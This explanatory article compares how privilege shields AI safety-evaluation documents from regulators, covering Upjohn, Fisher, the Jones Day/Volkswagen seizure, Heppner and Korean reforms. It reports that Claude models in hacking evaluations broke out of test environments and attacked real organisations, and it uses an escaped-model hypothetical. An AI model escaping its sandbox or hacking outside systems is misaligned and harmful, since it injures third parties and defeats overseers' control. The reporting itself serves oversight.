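# Legal privilege and regulators' access to AI safety evaluations

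## What legal privilege protects, and what a safety evaluation consists of

Legal privilege is a right to withhold certain confidential communications between a lawyer and a client from courts, public authorities and opponents in a lawsuit. It exists so that a client can tell a lawyer everything, including the damaging parts, without creating evidence. According to the OECD's *Treatment of Legally Privileged Information in Competition Proceedings* (2018), a background paper for competition regulators, 34 of the organisation's 36 member countries recognised some form of it at the time. They agreed much less on its scope, because each country strikes its own balance between an investigator's need for evidence and a client's need for candid advice.

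Privilege now matters in practice to AI companies because regulators have begun to demand documents about their safety tests. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the maker of a general-purpose AI model for the documentation the Act obliges it to draw up, and for any additional information needed to judge whether it complies (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). The Commission first used its new enforcement powers in August 2026, when it sent leading developers demands about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission's AI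 Office had already found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny (*EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The US Federal Trade Commission has also subpoenaed both companies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

### What a safety test leaves behind

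A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one common kind, the capture-the-flag exercise, which tests hacking ability. Testers give the model a fictional scenario, tell it that a piece of secret information (the "flag") is on another machine in the network, and leave it to break in by whatever method it finds.

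While the model works, software records its instructions, written reasoning and actions, in order, in a log, also called a transcript. Logs get very long. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, single runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a company may repeat an exercise thousands of times.

Testers use the logs to calculate scores, such as the share of runs in which the model did something dangerous. When Anthropic rebuilt one of its hacking exercises, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Someone then writes a report that explains the scores and draws conclusions from them. People discuss the report in emails, meetings and letters, and consider whether to release the model, what to fix first and whether the law requires the company to tell anyone. Lawyers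 often join at this stage, and sometimes much earlier.

A safety score is hard to interpret without knowing how the model was tested. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, distinguish tests run before a model's maker adds safeguards from tests run afterwards. The earlier test estimates the harm an attacker could do after getting round the safeguards, and the later test measures how well the safeguards hold. A model that could help build a weapon but reliably refuses to do so might be acceptable behind a monitored service and unacceptable as a free download. A regulator needs both results to identify such a model. Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had published by then and found that few tested both versions. Meta publicly described its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological and similar risks in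 a single sentence, which did not make clear which version it had tested.

Even an honest and fairly detailed report can mislead, as Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows. In July the company searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had left the exercise and broken into the real systems of outside organisations. Neither of the two victims it had reached by then had noticed. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, since the testers had told the models that they had no internet access and a misconfiguration had given it to them. In September, after rereading the transcripts more closely and running further experiments, the company withdrew much of this explanation and concluded that the models had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation and had acted recklessly.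 It had also found a fourth incident, which the July search had missed, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A regulator with only the July report would have known about three of the four incidents and had an explanation that Anthropic no longer believed.

Outsiders who rely on published reports routinely face this problem. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They recommend that independent auditors work from non-public material, and that companies publish a summarised or redacted report while boards and, in some cases, regulators receive the full one. Something similar already happens by agreement. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude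 Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, it received a version with passages that the public did not see.

A regulator could also run its own tests. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to do this, to appoint independent experts, and to request access to a model, including its source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). In May 2026, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, European authorities still had very little insight into Anthropic's Mythos model and depended on what companies chose to offer. A new test can show how a model behaves now, but not what the company found before release or who knew about it. To learn that, the regulator needs the company's own documents, some of which the company may claim are privileged.

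### Two protections and a duty of silence

US and English law recognize two main forms of legal privilege. One is lawyer-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client made to give or get legal advice, even when no lawsuit is expected. Confidentiality is always required but is not enough on its own. For example, lawyer-client privilege does not cover a secret memo between two engineers that involves no lawyer or legal advice.

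When the client is a company, the law must define which of its people count as the client. *Protecting legal privilege when using AI*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes the English definition as narrow, covering only the individuals whom the organisation has authorised to seek and receive legal advice, and the American definition as generally broader. If an engineer explains a failed test to the company's lawyers, lawyer-client privilege may therefore cover the conversation in New York but not in London.

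Work-product protection, which English and Commonwealth lawyers call litigation privilege, covers material prepared because of a lawsuit that is in progress or that the client has good reason to expect. It covers more than communications between lawyer and client. The American rule includes documents prepared by a party's consultant or agent, which matters for AI because outside firms do much of the testing. American work-product protection is also weaker than attorney-client privilege, because an opponent can obtain the material by showing a substantial need for it and an inability to get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. Even then, the court must shield the lawyer's impressions, opinions and legal theories. A test that a company runs on every model before release has no obvious lawsuit behind it, so a company seeking this protection for a routine evaluation would need to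 explain how it was prepared because of one.

Civil-law countries such as Germany and France, whose law rests on comprehensive codes, base protection on the lawyer's professional secrecy. A lawyer has a duty to keep a client's affairs confidential and a right to refuse when an authority asks about them. Section 203 of Germany's Criminal Code makes it a crime for a lawyer to divulge confidential information or documents without the client's consent, according to *Comparative Approaches to the Attorney-Client Privilege*.

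Secrecy and privilege usually have much the same effect, since the lawyer keeps quiet under both, but they differ when an investigator goes to the client instead. In the OECD's analysis, privilege is the client's right, so the client can invoke it over a letter in its own files. Where the law recognises only the lawyer's duty of secrecy, a document that has reached the client is in principle unprotected, because the client has no right of its own to assert. The history of litigation may explain part of the difference. French civil procedure has no equivalent of the American or English process that forces each side to hand over relevant documents, helpful or harmful, and parties in France generally produce only what supports their own case. A client whose opponent cannot demand its files has less need of a right to withhold them, unless a public authority with search powers investigates.

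### Trade secrets are a different matter

Companies often object to disclosing a document on the ground that it is confidential. They may mean that it contains valuable business information, such as the design of a model or the prompts in an unpublished test, or that it records a confidential exchange with a lawyer. Privilege concerns only the exchange with the lawyer. The OECD states that privilege does not protect trade secrets or other sensitive business information as such, though a lawyer's letter may discuss them.

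A successful privilege claim lets a company withhold a document from the regulator. A trade secrecy claim generally does not, but once the regulator has the document, trade secrecy limits who inside the agency may read it, whom the agency may show it to and whether the agency may publish any part of it.

Evaluation logs show why sensitivity and legal privilege should be kept separate. A log of a successful break-in may expose the victim and teach others the method, so there are good reasons to keep it from the public. Anthropic held back most of its incident transcripts in July to protect the organisations its models had attacked, and said in the same announcement that it was discussing a review in which METR would have access to all of them. Bowen and colleagues similarly recommend giving detailed methods and results to government bodies where security rules out publication. None of this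 involves a lawyer, and a company is wrong to treat a log as privileged merely because it is sensitive.

### Communications are protected and facts are not

The most important limit on lawyer-client privilege comes from a case involving Upjohn, an American drug maker. In January 1976 auditors discovered that one of its foreign subsidiaries had made payments to foreign officials to win government business. Outside counsel and Upjohn's general counsel (its chief in-house lawyer) sent a confidential questionnaire to the company's foreign managers and interviewed employees. Upjohn then voluntarily told the authorities about some of the payments. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, demanded the completed questionnaires and the lawyers' interview notes.

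In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a federal appeals court's rule that limited attorney-client privilege to senior managers in a position to act on the lawyers' advice. The justices reasoned that lawyers need information before they can give advice, and that the people in a company who have it are often middle- or lower-level employees. The employees' answers to the lawyers were therefore privileged.

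The appeals court had feared that such a broad privilege would spread a "zone of silence" over corporate affairs. The Supreme Court replied that the privilege "extends only to communications and not to facts". Nobody can compel a client to reveal what it told its lawyer, but the client may not refuse to disclose a relevant fact it knows merely because it also told the lawyer about it. The tax agency could still question Upjohn's employees directly. It had a list of the 86 people the lawyers had interviewed and had already spoken to some 25 of them. The Court accepted that reading the lawyers' files would have been more convenient, but said that convenience did not outweigh the reasons for the privilege.

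Litigants may learn the facts in a lawyer's notes from other sources, but the notes themselves stay protected. Some litigants misread Upjohn's sentence about facts as entitling them to any document that contains facts. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn’s Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who relied on that sentence to request the notes of the county lawyer who had investigated her complaint. In Upjohn, the Court was especially protective of interview notes that revealed the lawyers' thinking. It said the government would need to show far more than ordinary need to obtain them, and did not decide whether any showing could be enough.

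Under the rule in Upjohn, what a model did during a safety evaluation is a fact, and facts are not privileged. The log that recorded it is not a message to a lawyer, and sending a lawyer a copy does not make it one. The payments in Upjohn had happened whether or not a lawyer investigated, and people who remembered them could answer questions. The results of a model test, however, exist only because someone ran the test, and often no human watched it. If a lawyer ordered the test, the only record of the facts may be in material the company made for its lawyer. The Court reasoned that privilege leaves an investigator no worse off than if the client and lawyer had never spoken. For a test ordered by a lawyer, that is true only if the company would not have run the test without the lawyer.

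### One test, five documents

A single invented case will serve to compare the different legal systems. A company is about to release a new model and runs a set of hacking exercises on it. In a handful of runs the model gets out of the test environment and reaches the open internet. The company consults its law firm, and the law firm hires an outside testing firm to examine the model and report. By the release date five documents exist:

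- **Document A** is the raw logs and scores from the company's own exercises, on the company's servers.
- **Document B** is the outside testing firm's report, written for the law firm that hired it.
- **Document C** is the law firm's letter advising the company about the report, in the law firm's files.
- **Document D** is a copy of that same letter on the laptop of the company's head of safety.
- **Document E** is a set of notes on the matter by an in-house lawyer, an employee of the company whose independence some legal systems doubt.

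All five may mention that the model got out. A regulator who learns this from the logs doesn't need the letter to prove it. The letter would add how the company's lawyers interpreted the fact and what they advised the company to do about it.

Suppose the regulator now demands all five documents. Which ones it can obtain depends on three questions that countries answer differently. The first is whether it matters who holds a document, since C and D are the same letter, word for word, held in two places. The second is whether it matters who made a document and why. If it does, B might be protected because a law firm ordered it, and E might not be because its author is on the company's payroll. The third is which documents the regulator can demand regardless of privilege because the law requires the company to keep them or hand them over.

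## Where protection depends on the lawyer holding the document: Germany

In Germany, the custody rule protects a document only while a lawyer holds it. A prosecutor can usually seize Document D, the copy of the lawyers' letter on the safety chief's laptop, but usually not Document C, the same letter at the law firm. Even documents held by a lawyer are not always protected. In 2017 Munich prosecutors seized 185 binders and folders from a law firm's office, all from an internal investigation for Volkswagen, and no court, up to the European Court of Human Rights, ordered their return.

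### From a lawyer's silence to a ban on seizure

The rule comes from a witness's right to refuse to testify. Section 53 of the *German Code of Criminal Procedure* (2024) gives this right to members of certain professions, including lawyers and doctors, for what they learned in their work. A client can end the lawyer's right by releasing the lawyer from the duty of secrecy. Section 53a extends the right to people who take part in the lawyer's work, for instance under a contract, but the lawyer decides whether they use it. The right does not cover what in-house lawyers learn in that job.

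Section 97 keeps the police from getting around the lawyer's right to refuse testimony by taking the lawyer's file. It forbids them to seize letters between the accused and the lawyer, the lawyer's notes of what the accused confided, and other objects covered by that right. Under the second subsection, the ban applies only while the material is in the custody of someone entitled to refuse testimony, so it does not protect the client's own copy. Under the third subsection, custody by the lawyer's assistants also counts. The ban also lapses where facts point to the lawyer's involvement in the offence, or where the object came from the offence or was used to commit it.

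Defence lawyers and their clients get more protection. Section 148 entitles an accused person to communicate with defence counsel, orally and in writing, even in custody. German courts have long read it as also protecting defence papers in the accused's own hands from seizure, although its wording does not mention seizure, because a right to write to one's lawyer means little if the police may read the reply. A company that wants to protect papers on its own premises therefore has to show that they belong to its defence against an accusation and are not ordinary legal advice.

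Section 160a would seem to make these distinctions unnecessary if it governed seizures, but German lawyers disagree about whether it does. It bars any investigative measure against a lawyer that would probably yield information the lawyer may refuse to testify about, and it bars the use of any such information investigators obtain anyway. Parliament extended it to lawyers in general in December 2010, and the dispute has continued since then because its fifth subsection leaves section 97 unaffected. If section 160a governs seizures, a law firm's client files are off limits, but if section 97 alone governs them, prosecutors may search the firm for anything section 97 does not cover.

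### The search at Jones Day

The leading decision, *2 BvR 1405/17, 2 BvR 1780/17* (2018) of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG), arose from the investigation of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software made the exhaust treatment work differently in official tests than on the road. According to the decision, the US Department of Justice told Volkswagen, its subsidiary Audi and its American sales company on 18 September 2015 that it had opened a criminal investigation. Within days Volkswagen hired Jones Day, an international law firm, to advise it, establish what had happened and represent it before the American authorities.

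The firm investigated the whole group. Its lawyers interviewed more than 700 Volkswagen staff, according to the legal blog Dispute Resolution Germany. Audi gave them access, and its supervisory board arranged to see the Audi results through Volkswagen, but Audi never hired the firm itself. In January 2017 Volkswagen settled with the Department of Justice for $2.8 billion and admitted a statement of facts covering two engines, its own 2.0-litre and a 3.0-litre that Audi had developed.

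German prosecutors had divided the affair the same way. The Braunschweig office was investigating the 2.0-litre engine, and Volkswagen itself had been a party to that investigation since April 2016, facing a possible corporate fine. The Munich II office was investigating Audi's engine. With Volkswagen's agreement, Jones Day lawyers briefed the Munich prosecutors orally three times on their interim findings but refused to hand over anything in writing.

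On 1 March 2017 the Munich II public prosecutor's office opened a fraud investigation against persons unknown, involving some 80,000 cars. It obtained a warrant on 6 March and searched Jones Day's Munich office on 15 March. In its parallel decision on the firm's lawyers, the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) recorded that 59 of the 185 binders and folders came from the lawyers' own offices and 126 from a room that only the lawyers on the case could enter. The investigators also copied a large amount of electronic data, including files from one lawyer's laptop, an e-mail folder named "Diesel" with the firm's internal messages, and material downloaded from a server in Belgium.

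Although the papers were firmly in a lawyer's custody, the Munich courts let the prosecutors keep them. The courts held that section 97, as the special rule for seizures, displaces section 160a and protects only the trust between a lawyer and the person accused in the investigation at hand. That excluded Volkswagen, which was the client but had not been accused in Munich, and Audi, which was the more likely suspect but not a client.

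The Munich Local Court issued the warrant in the mistaken belief that Audi's supervisory board had hired Jones Day. On appeal, the Munich I Regional Court held that the mistake did not matter, because the warrant was defined by its subject, the engines Audi made, and not by who had hired the lawyers. It also refused to treat the corporate group as one client, because Audi was a separate legal person and Jones Day had possibly avoided representing it in case its interests conflicted with Volkswagen's.

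The Regional Court also doubted that Jones Day was carrying out a lawyer's ordinary mandate. Volkswagen's head of legal had described the firm as wholly independent and said it reported back only occasionally. To the judges, this looked more like an investigation that the American authorities would otherwise have run, outsourced to a firm the suspect was paying. They also rejected the distinction between oral briefings and written files, because in their view Volkswagen and its lawyers could not choose which findings the prosecutors got.

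Volkswagen won on one point, when the Regional Court ordered the prosecutors to return the data from the Belgian server and destroy any copies because they had not made the necessary request for legal assistance. The server's location delayed the prosecutors, but the ruling did not make the data privileged.

### Karlsruhe and Strasbourg

Volkswagen, Jones Day and three of the firm's lawyers filed complaints with the Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe, which had the material sealed while it considered them. On 27 June 2018 the court declined to take up any of the complaints.

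Volkswagen could challenge the seizure but not the search, since the offices were not its own. The BVerfG accepted that a company has a constitutional interest in deciding who sees information collected on its behalf, and that the prosecutors had interfered with it. But it found the interference justified because the lower courts' reading of the Code was defensible. The class of "other objects" in section 97 does not mention an accused, unlike the two before it, but if it covered every client's papers, those two narrower classes would have no purpose. The judges added that an absolute ban on evidence is for rare cases such as intrusions on human dignity, and that a lawyer's professional standing does not by itself justify one.

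Volkswagen's status as a party in Braunschweig did not help it in Munich, because the court treated the two engines as separate matters with different developers, decision-makers and technology. Audi's criminal complaint had prompted the Munich investigation, and Jones Day had assigned separate teams to the two engines in Germany. The court kept one exception open, for prosecutors who split a case to get round section 97.

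The other complaints were inadmissible. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints relating to the search of a law firm* (2018), an English summary of all five complaints, Jones Day is a partnership under Ohio law and had not shown that its main office was in Germany or elsewhere in the EU, so it could not rely on the fundamental rights in question. The lawyers could not rely on the inviolability of the office, because that right belongs to the business that occupies it, and the papers concerned the client's affairs, not their private lives. Together, the three rulings meant that nobody in the case could get a constitutional ruling on whether the search itself was lawful.

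The Constitutional Court's decision was narrower than the headlines suggested. The court reviews only whether the ordinary courts' reading of a statute was arbitrary or misjudged a fundamental right, not whether it was the best reading. The Federal Court of Justice, the highest criminal court, had twice left open whether section 97 protects clients who are not accused, so a German court remains free to read it more generously. Companies and law firms had hoped for clarity, as Taylor Wessing (2018) wrote, and they got it but disliked the result. *Confiscation of documents during internal investigations* (2018), by the law firm Noerr, called the court's standpoint "disappointingly formal".

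The firm and its three lawyers then complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, in applications 1022/19 and 1125/19. That court's starting point is more favourable to lawyers than that of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Its factsheet *Legal professional privilege* quotes a 2012 judgment in which the court found that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence, specifically protects the trust between lawyer and client, partly because an accused person's right not to incriminate himself depends on it. In *Kock and Others v. Germany* (2021), the court asked the parties whether the relationship between Jones Day and Volkswagen had also included Audi, and whether an independent observer had been at the search to keep protected papers from being taken away.

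The European Court of Human Rights agreed that the search had interfered with the applicants' rights but held that it was justified, and rejected the applications as manifestly unfounded. Pohlmann & Company's *ECHR confirms Federal Constitutional Court in Jones Day case* dates the ruling to 21 November 2024, while German court records date it to 22 October. One objection was that German courts had interpreted the seizure rules so differently that no lawyer could foresee the result. According to Noerr's *No ban on seizing documents from internal investigations*, the court answered that differing interpretations do not breach the Convention if a mechanism exists to resolve them, particularly where the German court followed the prevailing view.

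In assessing whether the search had been necessary, the judges relied, as the Munich courts had, on the distinction between client and suspect. The warrant covered only papers about Audi and explicitly excluded papers about Volkswagen's own engines, so in their view the search had not affected the relationship between Jones Day and its client. They also gave weight to the seriousness of the allegations, to what Volkswagen had admitted in the United States, and to the fact that prosecutors in Braunschweig could not use the Munich papers. Noerr cautiously concludes that papers about other companies in a group are unprotected at least where the client need not expect criminal consequences from them, and that slightly different cases are not yet settled.

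### When a company becomes a suspect

The main practical difficulty is deciding when a company counts as accused. German prosecutors cannot charge a company with a crime, but they can seek a fine against it for what its managers did, and the courts then give it a position like that of an accused person. The courts disagree about how early that position begins, and the decisions that the BVerfG reviewed range from strict to generous. In 2012 the Bonn Regional Court required the company to be a formal party already. The Munich judges required only a sufficient suspicion that a particular manager had committed an offence or neglected a duty of supervision. In July 2015, two months before the diesel scandal broke, the Braunschweig Regional Court seems to have required only that a company feared an investigation and therefore took legal advice or began an inquiry. It also appears to have extended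 the protection to subsidiaries, without giving reasons.

The Braunschweig approach would probably have protected Jones Day's files, but the Hamburg Regional Court's would not have, because in October 2010 that court read section 97 as protecting only the accused's own relationship with a lawyer. Like some other courts, Hamburg also sees no protected relationship between a company's lawyers and the employees they interview, reasoning that an employee's interests may be the opposite of the company's. The Constitutional Court held only that the constitution does not require the Braunschweig result, and did not choose between the two approaches as a matter of ordinary law. It added that without objective criteria nobody could reliably say where protection ends.

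The judges answered Volkswagen's argument for the generous view too briefly. On the Munich reading, a company that learns something has gone wrong gets no protection for its inquiry until suspicion has settled on one of its managers, so a company that investigates early is worse off than one that waits for the prosecutors. Volkswagen said this makes the company's own lawyer the prosecution's assistant. The judges replied that section 160a forbids Braunschweig to use the Munich papers against Volkswagen, even as a lead for further inquiries. That is a fair reply to Volkswagen, which already had protected status in Braunschweig, but it does little for a company that examined itself before any prosecutor was interested and later becomes the suspect in the same matter. The ban also doesn't keep the contents private. The BVerfG accepted that they could come out at an employee's trial or when victims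 inspect the file, and DW's *VW loses bid to block investigators* pointed out that this could help shareholders and car owners seeking damages.

The BVerfG reasoned, however, that if section 97 protected every client's papers, whether or not the client was under suspicion, a company could move incriminating documents to its lawyers or release only the favorable ones. Even an honest lawyer might serve as a "safehouse" for traces of undiscovered crimes. Large companies would have several motives for doing this, and prosecutors would find the abuse hard to prove because the evidence would be in files they could not open.

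This argument is strong for papers that existed before the lawyers arrived, but weaker for papers the lawyers made. Interview notes were never in the company's files, so nobody had moved them. Volkswagen pointed out that the original documents and the witnesses remained available to the prosecutors, who also searched Audi's headquarters and main sites in March 2017, as BloombergQuint's *VW Loses Legal Bid to Keep Diesel Scandal Report Under Wraps* (2018) describes. In Upjohn, the US Supreme Court had relied on much the same point to protect the lawyers' notes. The German judges instead found that taking the notes was proportionate, because they were valuable for checking what employees said later and prosecutors could get them nowhere else.

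The American and German courts were considering the same kind of document. The American court started from a privilege and asked whether the government's need could overcome it, while the German courts started from the duty to establish the truth and required a justification for every exception to it.

### The five documents under the custody rule

Section 97 limits seizures in criminal investigations and, as the Volkswagen case shows, also applies to companies facing a regulatory fine. Outside such proceedings, a regulator's own statute determines what it may request. If German investigators are looking into the escaped AI model with a view to a fine, the result depends on whether the company that hired the law firm is also the suspect.

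| Document | The law firm's client is the suspect | The suspect is another company in the group, or suspicion has not yet reached a manager |
|---|---|---|
| A: logs and scores on the company's servers | Seizable | Seizable |
| B: testing firm's report, in the law firm's files | Protected | Seizable on the Munich reading |
| C: law firm's letter, in its own files | Protected | Seizable on the Munich reading |
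| D: same letter, on the safety chief's laptop | Seizable, unless it is defence correspondence | Seizable, with little room for a defence argument |
| E: in-house lawyer's notes | Seizable | Seizable |

The entries for B and C are uncertain because both documents date from before the model's release, when no investigation was expected. The Munich Local Court took the view that protection covers only documents created after the company's involvement in proceedings became objectively foreseeable. On that view, a safety evaluation made before release would almost never qualify, regardless of who commissioned or held it.

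The testing firm will have its own copy of B. Section 53a seems to help protect that copy, since it covers people who take part in a lawyer's work under a contract, and section 97 extends the ban on seizure to what they hold. A testing firm that explains logs to the lawyers so that they can give advice fits this description well, while one that runs its usual tests and bills a law firm fits it badly. The wording of section 53a does not settle which cases in between are covered. The treatment of Jones Day suggests that the more independent the testers are, the less a court will see them as part of a lawyer's confidential work, even though their independence is also what makes their results trustworthy.

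Moving a report to the law firm can therefore protect that copy, but only if the client is the suspect, the timing is right and the lawyers are acting as lawyers. It does not protect the logs the testers used to write the report, which remain on the company's servers, or earlier drafts in an engineer's mailbox. Employees who watched the tests can still testify about what the model did. They may refuse to give answers that would expose them or close relatives to prosecution, but section 53 does not give them a lawyer's right to stay silent.

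Engineers need a safety report to repair the model, whereas a lawyer's opinion on past conduct may have no such use. Each copy they work from is outside the lawyer's custody. A company could keep the only copy at the law firm and brief its engineers orally. The report would then be well protected, but hardly anyone could check it against the logs. Most developers would presumably not run their safety work that way, and it would be odd for the law to reward them for doing so. Countries that protect the communication wherever the copy is held do not create this incentive.

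Pohlmann & Company advise corporate groups to consider carefully which of their companies hires the lawyers, and in some cases to use different firms for the criminal defence and the fact-finding. An AI developer whose American parent hires the law firm, while a European subsidiary is the company under investigation, would be in roughly the same position as Volkswagen in March 2017, which had no right to stop its files being taken from its lawyers' locked room.

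## Where protection follows the communication, whoever holds it

The United States, England and most other common-law countries treat Documents C and D alike. Privilege there protects what lawyer and client told each other in confidence, and the letter on the safety chief's laptop records the same exchange as the one in the law firm's files. In Upjohn, for example, the tax agency demanded the questionnaires from the company, and the company, as the client, could refuse.

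In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the federal judge Jed Rakoff restated the American test for privilege, which requires a confidential communication between client and lawyer, made to get or give legal advice. The test does not depend on where a copy is kept. England's Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 shields privileged items from police searches as long as whoever has them is entitled to have them.

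The German judges worried that a company might place incriminating papers with its lawyers to protect them, and a rule like this has to address that risk. American law does so by considering a paper's status before it reached the lawyer.

### Sending a paper to a lawyer adds nothing

The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fisher v. United States* (1976), which decided two tax cases together. In each, agents interviewed taxpayers who were under investigation. Soon afterwards, the taxpayers got the working papers for their tax returns from their accountants and gave them to their lawyers. The tax agency learned where the papers were and ordered the lawyers to produce them.

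Justice Byron White, writing for the Court, reasoned that because the privilege keeps relevant evidence out of court, it should apply only where it is needed to encourage clients to be candid. It therefore covers only disclosures that a client might not have made without it. A client who hands over an existing document that the government could already have demanded from them is no worse off, because the government can't get it any more easily from the lawyer. Clients will hand over such documents anyway, so the privilege need not cover them.

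The same reasoning helps a client who could lawfully have refused to produce a paper. A lawyer who receives that paper for legal advice may refuse too, since clients would otherwise keep such papers from their lawyers. The taxpayers relied on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to compel people to testify against themselves. The Court answered that handing over an accountant's papers was hardly testimony, because the taxpayers had not written them and the agency already knew they existed and who had them. All eight justices who took part agreed on the result. A company could not have made this argument, as White cited a line of cases in which the custodians of corporate records had to produce them however incriminating they were.

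Under Fisher, an AI developer cannot protect Document A by sending the original logs to its lawyers and keeping nothing, because the regulator can demand them from the law firm. Under the same rule, an American prosecutor could have obtained any pre-existing company papers that the lawyers had collected in Jones Day's Munich office, but their interview notes would have been almost impossible to obtain after Upjohn. The German courts decided that section 97 did not apply and let the prosecutors keep both.

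Fisher is less helpful for a paper that did not exist before the client spoke to a lawyer. White's test depends on whether the client would have made the disclosure without the privilege, and a developer can argue that it would never have ordered a particular test report if a regulator could read it. Document B raises this problem, and moving it from one office to another does not change whether the privilege protects it.

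### Papers made with a chatbot

In Heppner, the judge applied the old rule to records of a defendant's conversations with an AI model. A grand jury had charged Bradley Heppner, an executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. When FBI agents arrested him in November 2025, they searched his home and seized, among other things, about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. After receiving a grand jury subpoena and learning that he was the target of the investigation, Heppner had used Claude to write reports on his possible defence, whose contents he later shared with his lawyers. The prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the judge had ruled.

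Rakoff ruled for the government in February 2026. The documents failed at least two of the three parts of the test. Claude is not a lawyer, and that alone defeated the privilege claim. Heppner also had no reason to expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect users' conversations, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Purpose was the closer question. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them, but conceded that they had not told him to. Giving his lawyers the results afterwards did not help, because unprivileged papers are not "alchemically changed into privileged ones" when a client shares them with counsel.

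This reasoning did not depend on the agents finding the papers in the defendant's house. A letter from Heppner's lawyer in the same drawer would have been privileged, and the chatbot reports would have been no better protected if he had left them only at his lawyer's office.

The judge also refused work-product protection, since Heppner had made the documents on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. This half of the ruling is less secure. Rakoff openly disagreed with a 2021 decision from the same court, *Shih v. Petal Card*, which had protected papers a litigant prepared without a lawyer's direction. A month later a federal court in Colorado decided *Morgan v. V2X*, a civil case. *우리 회사 법률자문, 어떤 화면에 입력되고 있나* (정 and 박, 2026), a Korean column by two lawyers on legal advice and AI tools, reports that the Colorado court held that using a public chatbot does not by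 itself give up work-product protection.

An AI company's staff are especially likely to produce such papers. Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot to analyse why the model escaped and forwards the answer to the legal department. On Rakoff's reasoning, the answer is not privileged. Using the company's own model on its own servers would avoid disclosure to an outsider, but the model would still not be a lawyer, and no lawyer would have asked for the analysis. Rakoff left open the possibility that Claude could arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent, like an accountant whom a law firm brings in to explain the books, if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use it.

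### Two countries that moved away from custody

The Swiss parliament changed the rule in September 2012, and the reform took effect on 1 May 2013 across criminal, civil, administrative and cartel procedure. Article 264 of the Criminal Procedure Code now forbids the seizure of documents from a person's dealings with a lawyer, wherever they are and whenever they were written. A parallel provision in the Administrative Procedure Act lets a party withhold such documents from an authority, so the protection also applies to ordinary regulatory demands.

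The Swiss rule covers the accused and also "another person" and that person's lawyer, a protection Volkswagen could not get in Munich. The lawyer must have the right to practise under the Swiss Lawyers Act, which extends to lawyers from the EU but not to Americans in general, and must not be a suspect in the same matter. The lawyer's status matters more when protection does not depend on where a document is held. A developer advised by a firm in San Francisco therefore cannot assume that the firm's letter is protected in Zurich.

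South Korea was slower to protect the communication itself. Articles 112 and 219 of its Criminal Procedure Act let lawyers refuse the seizure of items they hold for clients that concern another person's secrets, but clients had no such right. In decision 2009Do6788 (2012), the Supreme Court considered a lawyer's written opinion that investigators had seized. It declined to recognise a privilege that no statute contained and instead applied the hearsay rule to the opinion.

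Investigators made use of the gap. BKL's *Korea Introduces Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026), a note by a large Seoul law firm, describes how officials of the Korea Fair Trade Commission, the competition authority, obtained outside lawyers' memoranda from business departments. *Lawyer Consultation Used as Evidence Against the Company?*, a lawyer's column in Bizhankook, reports several cases in which regulators used law firms' opinions to prove that a company had broken the law. On this account, a company that paid for advice did worse than one that went ahead without any, and lawyers hesitated to put plain warnings in writing. The columnist is a partner in a law firm and has an interest in the matter, but the incentive to avoid written advice is real.

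### Decision 2024Mo730

The change came in early 2026, from the courts and the legislature within a few weeks of each other. The Supreme Court of Korea's decision 2024Mo730 of 20 February 2026, *압수수색검증처분 일부취소 결정에 대한 재항고*, concerned an appeal over the partial cancellation of a seizure from a company that sold investment funds. Prosecutors had charged the company, its chief executive and two employees with fraud over failing funds, and the trial court acquitted all four in December 2022. While the prosecutors' appeal against the acquittals was pending, investigators got a warrant on a separate suspicion that included taking improper payments. In July 2023 they seized phones and computer data from the company's office and elsewhere, sorted the material, and kept about 120,000 emails and other items as evidence. These included the defence lawyers' opinions, draft statements and planned questions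 for witnesses in the fraud case.

The court based its answer on the constitutional right to the assistance of counsel. It reasoned that this right requires secrecy, because suspects who cannot rely on secrecy will hesitate to tell their lawyers enough. Investigators therefore may not, in principle, seize records of legal advice on a criminal case that a suspect or defendant and defence counsel have produced between them. The material in this case came from the clients' side, so the ruling goes beyond the protection that Articles 112 and 219 gave the lawyer.

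There are exceptions for consent and for a serious public interest, such as a lawyer's own part in the crime. Judges must apply the public-interest exception strictly, weighing the gravity of the suspected offence, the value of the material as evidence and the damage to the right to counsel. Here the suspected offence was not trivial, but the material was not essential to proving it and there was no sign that the lawyers were accomplices. The court considered taking a defendant's trial preparation in the middle of the trial a grave interference.

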